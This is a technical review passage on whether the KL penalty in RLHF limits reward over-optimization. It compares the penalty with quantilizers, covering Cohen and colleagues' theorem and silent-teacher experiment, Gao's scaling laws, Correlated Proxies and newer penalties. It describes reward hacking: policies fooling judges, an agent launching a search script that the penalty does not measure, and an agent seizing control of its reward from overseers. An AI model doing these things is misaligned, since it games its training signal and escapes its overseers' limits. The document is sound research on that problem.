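The reference policy stands in for a policy that people trust, but it is only a learned imitator of that policy. Training makes the trusted policy's divergence from the imitator small, and the KL penalty keeps the new policy's divergence from the imitator small. Neither limits the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy never presses a certain button, and the imitator, having seen too little data to rule this out, presses it one time in a thousand. The trusted policy's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But a new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the trusted policy.

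In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024; final version at UAI 2025), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an optimizer can exploit this kind of uncertainty. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators choose their actions. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of length halves its initial weight.

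The proof works by pairing hypotheses. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators, and construct a second one that agrees with it until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and from then on maximizes the proxy reward. The second program is longer only by the bits it takes to describe the event, the reward, a target score and a search procedure. Call the extra length $\Delta$ bits. No data from before the event can distinguish the two hypotheses, so the second always keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. The same holds for every hypothesis, so when the event happens, the imitator gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to maximizing from then on. A policy that maximizes for certain therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies by it, so its bound is about twice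 as loose as necessary.)

The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy goes on maximizing or on how safely the demonstrators behaved. The policy can also imitate the reference policy at first, which keeps its divergence at zero, so all of the allowed divergence is still available when something simple and new happens.

More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, most simple events have already happened, so the simplest event still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a date that hasn't arrived yet is an unprecedented event, and some future dates have very short descriptions.

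The theorem shows that a policy with a nearly maximal proxy reward can have a small divergence, but the claim that such a policy is dangerous is a separate premise. Cohen and colleagues argue for it with the case of an agent that could get the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the reward from its overseers. The size of $\Delta$ also restricts what the theorem establishes. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text are about 14 bits, and a search procedure alone would probably take far more than that. So the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime limit of 10 nats would fail, and Cohen and colleagues say that the danger arises unless the lifetime limit is fairly tight. But with a limit of 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes a million tokens may diverge by 10,000 nats in total, which is enough for a program of 1.8 kilobytes.

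### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real language model. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, as both the reference policy and the student in a chat. The agent they trained played the teacher, and its proxy reward was the positivity of the student's replies, rated from 0 to 1 by a small sentiment classifier.

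They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token chat.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, apparently more than the student's usual replies did, and empty messages leave room for more replies in the chat. The teacher used a large part of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added very little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies.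 With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its budget on the same switch but only partly succeeded.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model against 10-nat agent | Untrained, 85% | Untrained, 71% |
| Untrained model against 20-nat agent | Untrained, 89% | Untrained, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real teachers than from that of the model of them.

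They then retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halves the divergence allowed per token. This did not make the behavior more normal. Empty messages were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, because more of the chat came after the switch. They advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can produce a lasting change in behavior, provided the new behavior is simple enough for the reference policy to continue it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test the link between high reward and simplicity, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The setup used one deliberately crude reward and a small trained component on top of Mixtral, and the worst outcome was that the teacher was rude.

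### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the reference policy should be a different kind of imitator. They don't blame KL divergence, which at least rules out anything impossible under the reference policy. They prove that total variation distance, another common measure, behaves worse. Under a limit on that distance, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the proxy reward, even when the reference policy is the trusted policy itself.

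Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which they describe as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It considers hypotheses about the demonstrators from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight so far. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any hypothesis in this set assigns. If three plausible models of a trader give market manipulation probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help.

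If $\alpha$ is small enough, the set very probably contains the true demonstrator at all times. The imitator's probabilities are then never higher than the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. This was not guaranteed in the button example.

This result is strongest for things the demonstrators never do. For things they do rarely, the problem from the previous section remains, where a one-in-a-million harm could become common at 0.08 nats. A quantilizer built on the pessimistic imitator would fix that too. It gives each action at most $1/q$ times the imitator's probability, and the imitator's probability is at most the demonstrator's, so Taylor's bound would hold relative to the demonstrators themselves.

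Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator, or how to approximate it well enough to rely on. The agent must also be able to ask for help, although according to an earlier result, the probability of asking falls toward zero over time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a different way to make agents wary of novelty. The agent considers it possible for its reward to fall to a large negative number, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it has a lot to lose and becomes averse to the risk of novel schemes.

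### Starting a stronger optimizer

The KL penalty does poorly on Arbital's requirement that a mild optimizer not build a hard one, because it measures only how surprising the agent's text is under the reference policy. Suppose that, under the reference policy, a coding agent would respond to one task in a thousand by writing a script that searches as hard as it can for the highest score. An agent that always writes such a script, but otherwise follows the reference policy, has a divergence of 6.9 nats. Running the script adds nothing to the divergence, however long it takes, because the policy doesn't generate the script's steps as tokens. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69 points, so the best policy writes the script more than half the time if the search raises the score by more than that.

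A reply to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a similar point from intuition. The commenter thinks the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence and hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model could write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The penalty actually covers the whole text, but the total stays small if every step of the argument is plausible, so the commenter's conclusion still holds.

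A quantilizer over whole policies does better, because its cap also limits how often it delegates and its bound on harm includes whatever the script then does. The table compares the two for the one-in-a-thousand script. The delegation columns show the highest frequency of delegation that each limit allows. The gain columns show how far a policy could raise the average score under each limit, in standard deviations, if scores are normally distributed under the reference policy and the policy uses the whole limit to raise the score.

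| Limit in nats (and matching q) | Delegation, KL limit | Delegation, quantilizer | Gain, KL limit | Gain, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.90) | 3.7% | 0.11% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.69 (0.5) | 17% | 0.2% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.3 (0.1) | 43% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4.6 (0.01) | 75% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 6.9 (0.001) | 100% | 100% | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The quantilizer offers protection only while $q$ is well above the base rate of delegation. It offers none in the last row, and hard tasks require a smaller $q$. If a good result takes a thousand steps and half of the reference policy's choices at each step would ruin it, $q$ has to be about $2^{-1000}$. At much larger values of $q$, starting a strong optimizer may well already be the most common way to reach the top fraction. A learned reference policy has the same effect. By Cohen and colleagues' argument, it gives a maximizing policy a base probability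 of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, and a quantilizer with a $q$ that small may follow that policy every time.

The best defense of the KL penalty is that it still works if it is tight enough. Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, and the first row of the table shows delegation falling to a few percent, but the largest possible gain in the score also falls, from 3.7 standard deviations to 0.45. A 0.1-quantilizer would hold delegation to 1 percent and still allow a gain of 1.8. The defense is stronger if the reference policy almost never delegates, but developers now train coding agents on many tasks where running a solver or a search script is normal.

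The same limitation applies to any method that stays close to human behavior. In the LessWrong thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the paper's approach stops working as soon as people want an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if past rewards are a good guide in a new situation, past normal behavior may be too. The first replied that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, saying that their approach produces systems that are somewhat better than people and not catastrophic, and that they have no plan for getting the best performance.

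A third commenter suggested measuring divergence at several scales, on the tokens and on a high-level summary of what the agent did. This might help with delegation, since "wrote a script to search for the highest score" could be improbable as a summary even when every line of the transcript reads naturally. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether strange behavior produces improbable summaries.

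## Does the KL penalty limit reward over-optimization in experiments?

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true reward, and asking people for it at every stage of training is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They found that the KL penalty did little to limit over-optimization. Many later experiments copy their design.

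### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues call the large model the gold reward model. It has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

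Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed two simple curves:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(A - B\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(A - B \log d)$$

$A$ stands for the early gains and $B$ for the losses that eventually overtake them. Both depend on the method and the proxy model, and larger proxies have a smaller $B$. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

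Measured relative to its peak, each curve has the same shape for any $A$ and $B$. The table gives the gain at other divergences as a share of the peak gain.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | Worse than the start | 0% |

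This is a good argument for mild optimization in general. Stopping at a quarter of the best divergence gives up at most a quarter of the gain, while going to four times the best divergence can lose all of it. Someone who doesn't know where the peak is should stop early. (The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down very close to the starting policy, where it has an infinite slope.)

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picked "A sponge". Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are noisy, but the pothole result also illustrates that the gold model is only a substitute for human judgment.

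### The penalty as early stopping

In all of those reinforcement-learning runs, β was zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for a single policy and proxy. Stronger penalties made the KL divergence level off, and the gold score leveled off with it. But the curves of gold score against divergence overlapped for different penalties. A run with no penalty, stopped at the same divergence, would have reached the same gold score, so they compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

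The penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence, as the theory of exponential tilting predicts. But it did not raise the gold model's score, so the gap between proxy and gold grew wider. For this reason, the penalty was left out of the other experiments.

The evidence for this finding is that the curves overlap on a plot, but two policies with the same gold score and divergence can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues did not report how far apart the penalized and early-stopped models were, and they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

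The comparison run had no explicit KL penalty, but it was still restrained. PPO, the training algorithm, limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the starting policy. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that this built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, for unknown reasons.

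If the finding is right, the penalty can still be useful, because stopping early is a way of optimizing mildly and a penalized run settles down without monitoring. But developers have to choose β, and they can't tell from the proxy score when β is too small. To choose well, they need some measure of the true reward, which they could also have used to decide when to stop.

Gao and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which caps the likelihood ratio as a quantilizer does. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n showed more optimization and more over-optimization, because reinforcement learning needs much more divergence for the same gain. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods optimize. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher gold score. So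 the cap gave best-of-n no visible advantage in average quality. This isn't evidence against Taylor's theorem, which limits harm from rare outputs, because such harm would barely change an average over ordinary prompts.

### Later evidence on the same curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4 to judge how often a policy's answers beat human-written ones, and Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

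It also tested a correction for length, since preference data often favors longer answers. The correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse. Policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on length than policies with a larger one. A tight limit on divergence may therefore lead to crude shortcuts, because a simple change in behavior uses less of the budget than a subtle improvement. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is a more extreme case of such a shortcut.

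Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace over-optimization to gaps in the preference data. In their example, one option is truly worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of the good option with one bad option, but only one comparison with the other. Under their model of human choice, that single comparison favors the bad option 27 percent of the time. When that happens, a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives the rarely seen option an infinitely higher score than the good one.

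No KL penalty can fix this. If the reference policy chooses evenly among the three options, always choosing the bad one has a KL divergence of only ln 3, or 1.1 nats, and no β makes the penalty outweigh an infinite score. In practice, developers stop training the reward model long before its scores become infinite, but the same error occurs on a smaller scale.

Zhu and colleagues instead changed how the reward model learns, gradually replacing each human label with a mixture of the label and the model's own prediction. Comparisons that the data barely cover then have little effect. They tested this with a 125-million-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps, while with their modified one it kept rising.

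### A penalized run can still fail

Researchers use small KL coefficients. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03, and Gao and colleagues mostly used zero. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tried a wide range and got their best language-model result at 0.025. At that value, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one output over another by $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, for each point of difference in proxy reward. What a point means depends on the reward model's scale, so coefficients from different projects are hard to compare directly.

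Their language-model experiment follows Gao's design. The policy has 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model has 70 million, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the true reward. They ran each setting five times, changing only the random seed.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs | Median win rate against the reference policy | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
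| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 | – | – |
| KL penalty, best coefficient | 16.81 | 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9–53.8% |
| Chi-squared penalty, best coefficient | 16.94 | 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0–54.0% |

GPT-4o-mini judged the win rates. Without a penalty, training made the model far worse than it was at the start. With the KL penalty, the typical run improved a little, but one of the five runs hacked the reward, and its answers beat the reference policy's only about 12 percent of the time. This happened at the best coefficient, which the team could identify only because they had a true reward to check. The chi-squared penalty didn't help the typical run much more, but none of its five runs failed.

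These results don't contradict Gao's. They show that a KL penalty is much better than optimizing without limit, which Gao and colleagues would also expect. The experiment doesn't test whether the penalty does better than stopping early, because the unpenalized runs continued to the end of training and none was stopped at the same divergence as the penalized runs.

### Small changes that add up

*Correlated Proxies* also compares penalties in four simulated environments where an agent acts many times. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and an unpenalized agent learned to stop a car on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic could move freely. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In the diabetes simulation, the agent gives a patient insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the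 last, a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered.

The usual KL penalty compares what the two policies would do in each situation. The team also tried penalties on the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. If a policy makes ordinary choices but ends up in unusual situations, its divergence is small under the usual penalty and large under the occupancy penalty.

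The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
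| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented a collapse in all four environments, but in two of them it did no better than the base policy. Penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions made a much bigger difference than replacing KL with chi-squared, especially in the insulin environment. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at every step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

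One of their proofs uses an even simpler case. An agent usually starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one. Suppose the base policy has a 1 percent chance of making this move at each step, and a new policy has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. But if each later step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the share of time in the bad state rises from half to two thirds. They prove that, for any such penalty on actions and any coefficient, there is an environment where a policy gets a better penalized score than the base policy but a worse true reward.

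For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two kinds of KL penalty are the same, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because what happens next also depends on how the tools or users respond. The team expects language-model training to move toward such agents, which would make this weakness of the ordinary penalty more important.

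The results depended on the form of the occupancy penalty. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in the traffic simulation, worse than the ordinary KL penalty, while KL on states alone was the best method in the pandemic simulation. Occupancy can't be computed exactly in large environments, so the team trained a second network to estimate the ratios and clipped its output to keep training stable. They also chose each coefficient by its true reward, so the table shows what each method can do when the true reward is available for tuning.

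### Changing the penalty, or replacing it

Much recent work is motivated by the concern that the KL penalty limits how much models can improve. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) studies two alternatives. The simpler one, reference resets, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, resets led to policies for which the reward model was more accurate.

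In theory, resets are a weaker penalty. If training reaches the optimum at each stage, the first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the next stage multiplies the result by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ stages with the same reward, the policy is

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{k r/\beta}$$

This is the same policy that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. For example, five stages at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one stage at 0.02. Any further benefit must come from the path training takes or from its not reaching the optimum. For mild optimization, this means that resets remove the fixed anchor, and only the number of resets limits how much further the policy can move from the original.

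Iterated RLHF looks similar to resets, but it also collects fresh human labels from the current policy and retrains the reward model each round. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $B\,d \log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score peaks for a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. The estimate assumes that $A$ and $B$ stay the same and that distances add up from round to round. It also depends on the new labels, which resets don't provide.

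Ackermann and colleagues' other method replaces the KL penalty with a penalty proportional to the squared length of the training gradient, the vector that measures how the expected reward changes as the model's parameters change. They argue that reward hacks are often sharp peaks, where two nearly identical answers have very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes smoothly, at least one of those scores must be wrong. Keeping the gradient small steers training toward flatter regions, where such pairs are rarer.

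In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy learned to fool the judge even though the judge had the correct answers, and the true score collapsed just as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented this. The method also reportedly beat a KL penalty in RLHF and on math problems with rule-based scoring.

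Their theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe text. It also covers only sharp errors, and they say the theory does not show whether the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong. A reward model that gives every flattering answer a high score could be wrong in this way.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty selectively when training diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In one example, the proxy rewards legible text, and ordinary training produced readable signs in noisy, unrealistic pictures. Their method ranks each batch of images by the proxy and by two other reward models, then penalizes only the images that the proxy ranks much higher than the other two do. It also updates the reference model periodically. They find that penalizing about 10 percent of the images is enough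 to prevent reward hacking.

This is close to the opposite of a quantilizer. Taylor's bound holds even when nobody knows where the errors are, while gating works only if the other reward models reveal them. An exploit that works on all three models gets no penalty. In a small demonstration with artificial data, He and colleagues count it as a success that their training found a high-reward region that was very improbable under the original model. That may be desirable for image quality, but mild optimization is meant to make reaching such regions rare.

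### Does envelope sampling cap the likelihood ratio?

Envelope sampling, from Dandapanthula and colleagues, looks more like quantilization because its guarantee includes a largest likelihood ratio. It is a method for choosing which outputs experts should label before training. Each output gets a score equal to the highest probability it could have after training on any corrected reward that seems plausible. Rescaling these scores to add up to 1 gives the envelope distribution, and experts label samples from it.

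Their theorem bounds how much worse the trained model is than one trained on the true reward:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta} \cdot C \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\text{remaining reward error})$$

$C$ is the largest likelihood ratio between any policy that training might produce and the distribution of labeled outputs, and the variance is also taken over the labeled outputs. The envelope minimizes the worst-case $C$. Because $C$ is measured against the labeled outputs, it does not limit how far the trained model moves from the reference policy. The model is still an exponentially tilted policy, and the tilt will exploit any error that remains after labeling.

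The method can still help a lot. In the earlier case, bad outputs have a total probability of 0.001 and a score advantage of 1, with β = 0.1. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. By their theorem, with 95 percent probability, a model trained with about 71,000 labels on the reference policy's outputs would still give bad outputs at least 73 percent of the time. With the same probability, about 1,540 labels on outputs drawn from the envelope would cut the rate to about one in 22 million.

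But the number of labels grows with the number of bad outputs. A million different bad outputs would take about 34 million labels, so in practice the corrections have to generalize to unlabeled outputs. The envelope also relies on the assumption that the judge's errors stay within a certain size, which, according to the paper, people typically cannot verify.

### Experiments on quantilizers themselves

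The direct evidence on quantilizers is thin by comparison. Carey's experiments included no learner with a KL penalty. The quantilizers beat unpenalized reinforcement learners, but any reasonable limit on optimization probably would have, just as the KL penalty beat no penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one of the three environments, so the claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong.

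That one success, at hopping with $q = 0.01$, also took a lot of data for a simple task. Carey and a student volunteer recorded about 3,800 attempts by hand, so the top 1 percent contained only about 38 to learn from. In the pinball game, where the theory applied, lowering $q$ had no clear effect even on the proxy reward, which suggests that the trained networks were not very good quantilizers.

Carey argues that methods that add an imitation term to the reward can cause unlimited losses when the reward is wrong. His proof covers methods that choose a single action, which may be one the demonstrators would never take. It doesn't apply directly to a KL-penalized policy, which never takes such actions, but very rare actions could still cause large losses.

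A fair comparison would require training a KL-penalized policy and a quantilizer from the same reference policy on the same flawed reward, matching them on KL divergence or proxy reward, and measuring both average quality and the frequency of rare disasters. Gao's comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-n comes closest, but it measured only average scores, and its reinforcement learning policies were trained without a KL penalty.

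### How far the functional claim holds

For ordinary reward errors, the KL penalty acts somewhat like a mild optimizer. At a well-chosen strength, it kept most runs from the collapse that unpenalized training caused, and the typical model ended up slightly better than its reference. Gao's result suggests that the penalty protects by limiting how far training goes, with no sign that it steers training toward better outputs. This protection is lost if the penalty is too weak, and the trained policy stays close to the reference if it is too strong.

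The claim is weaker for agents that act over many steps, because a penalty on actions can miss small changes that add up. It is also weaker for errors that the labelers share. The gold-model experiments can't reveal these errors, because the gold model defines the right answer.

None of these experiments tests protection against rare disasters, which is the main reason to want a quantilizer. If one answer in 10,000 became catastrophic, the average gold score would barely change unless the gold model gave that answer an enormous negative score. The arguments that a quantilizer would provide this protection and that the KL penalty does not are still mathematical.

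## Where did the KL penalty in RLHF come from, and what reasons were given for it?

Control theorists were already penalizing KL divergence from a reference distribution in 2006, ten years before Taylor's paper on quantilizers, and the idea reached language models through work on reinforcement learning. This history counts against the claim that RLHF's developers took the penalty from the AI safety literature. The reasons given for the penalty changed over time. The first had nothing to do with faulty rewards, but later ones come close to the case for mild optimization.

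### A price on control

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, with the smallest total penalty. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces the branch called KL control to Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen. In Todorov's version, a system left alone moves from state $x$ to state $x'$ with probability $p(x' \mid x)$. The controller replaces these probabilities with its own, $u(x' \mid x)$, and tries to minimize a penalty $q(x)$ for each state it visits plus the KL divergence of $u$ from $p$. According to *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014), this divergence reflects how much the control changes the system's normal behavior. The laws of physics are built into $p$, because a move that the uncontrolled system can't make has probability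 zero, so the penalty is infinite if the controller gives that move any probability.

One reason for the penalty is that the problem would be trivial without it. As *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains, a controller that could choose any probabilities for free would send the system straight to the cheapest state. Another is that KL divergence makes the problem easy to solve. Let $v(x)$ be the lowest total cost from state $x$ onward, in a task that eventually ends:

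$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \Big\{ \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + \mathbb{E}_u[v(x')] \Big\}$$

The minimization is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and $-v$ as the reward, so the best control is an exponentially tilted version of $p$. Substituting it and writing $z = e^{-v}$ turns the equation into

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$$

This equation is linear in $z$, so standard linear algebra solves it. The usual equations of optimal control are much harder to solve because they contain a minimum. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), by Kappen, Gómez and Opper, describes the solution as the free dynamics multiplied by the exponentiated costs and rescaled.

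The penalty also has a physical meaning. If a system moves with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the controller shifts the average movement by $u$, the KL divergence is $u^2/2\sigma^2$. This is the familiar quadratic penalty on effort, in which pushing twice as hard quadruples the penalty. The controller stays near the passive dynamics only because moving away from them takes effort, so the argument doesn't require any doubt about $q$.

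### Limits on each update

Reinforcement learning researchers used KL divergence for a different purpose, to keep an agent from changing too much at once. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) argued that policy improvements often lose information, which leads to premature convergence and implausible solutions. Their method limits the KL divergence (also called relative entropy) at each update. *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (2017) describes this as a bound on the divergence between successive distributions over states and actions, so it limits changes in which states the agent reaches as well as which actions it takes there. The occupancy penalties in *Correlated Proxies* also measure divergence between distributions over states and actions, but they measure it from a fixed base policy rather than from the previous update.

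*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, gives a more precise reason. The algorithm uses data collected by the old policy to estimate how good a new policy would be, and this estimate is reliable only if the two policies are similar. The theory shows that the new policy's true performance is at least the estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the old policy and the new one. Maximizing this lower bound would guarantee improvement but allow only tiny steps, so TRPO instead caps the divergence (in practice, its average over states). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a variant that, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), replaces the cap with either a penalty or clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probabilities far from 1.

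This has something in common with mild optimization, since it limits how far an optimizer can rely on an estimate. But after each update, the new policy becomes the reference for the next one, and the agent collects fresh data.

Suppose each update maximizes the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Each update then multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\eta}$, and $k$ updates multiply them by $e^{kr/\eta}$, as with the reference resets described earlier. If the objective also subtracts β times the divergence from a fixed reference $\pi_0$, the policy after $k$ updates is

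$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{a_k r}, \qquad a_{k+1} = \frac{\eta\, a_k + 1}{\eta + \beta}, \qquad a_0 = 0$$

Here $a_k$ converges to $1/\beta$ whatever the value of η, which gives the same tilted policy as before. The table uses the flattery example with η = 1 and β = 1. In that example, the reference policy flatters 10 percent of the time and the proxy reward is 1 for flattery.

| Updates | Chance of flattery, step penalty only | Chance of flattery, step penalty and fixed reference |
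|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 19% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 23% |

In the middle column, no single update moves the policy by more than 0.12 nats. The step penalty controls how fast the policy changes, and where it ends up depends on the fixed reference.

People easily confuse the two devices because a typical RLHF run contains both, and because one early version of PPO had its own KL penalty, with an adjustable coefficient, measured from the previous policy. The step limit and the RLHF penalty also differ in direction. TRPO averages the log-ratio over the old policy's actions, while the RLHF penalty averages it over the new policy's outputs. Raising the probability of an output from one in a million to 1 percent gives a divergence of 0.082 nats in the RLHF direction but only about 0.010 in TRPO's, because the old policy almost never produces that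 output. A step limit is therefore a weaker guard against rare exploits, even apart from letting the reference drift toward them.

### A fixed reference for noisy estimates

Fox, Pakman and Tishby's 2015 paper, *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, uses a fixed reference policy to reduce a bias in an agent's cost estimates. The agent has noisy estimates of what each action costs, and an ordinary algorithm updates as if the agent will take the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate is usually too low. If ten actions all truly cost 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the ten estimates averages −0.54. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. The same selection effect causes over-optimization.

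Their algorithm, G-learning, penalizes KL divergence from a simple prior policy that the designers choose before learning starts. They recommend a prior that contains all of the designers' knowledge "but nothing more", which usually meant giving every action an equal chance. In a maze with random costs, G-learning produced less biased estimates and better policies than the competing methods, averaged over 100 runs.

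In another test, an agent had to walk along a cliff. The ordinary learner took the short path at the edge and sometimes fell off when it took a random exploratory step. G-learning initially kept away from the edge, because an agent there has to rule out the downward step, which takes it far from the random prior. In open ground, acting at random does little harm. The penalty therefore steered the agent toward places where mistakes do less harm, which resembles the purpose of mild optimization.

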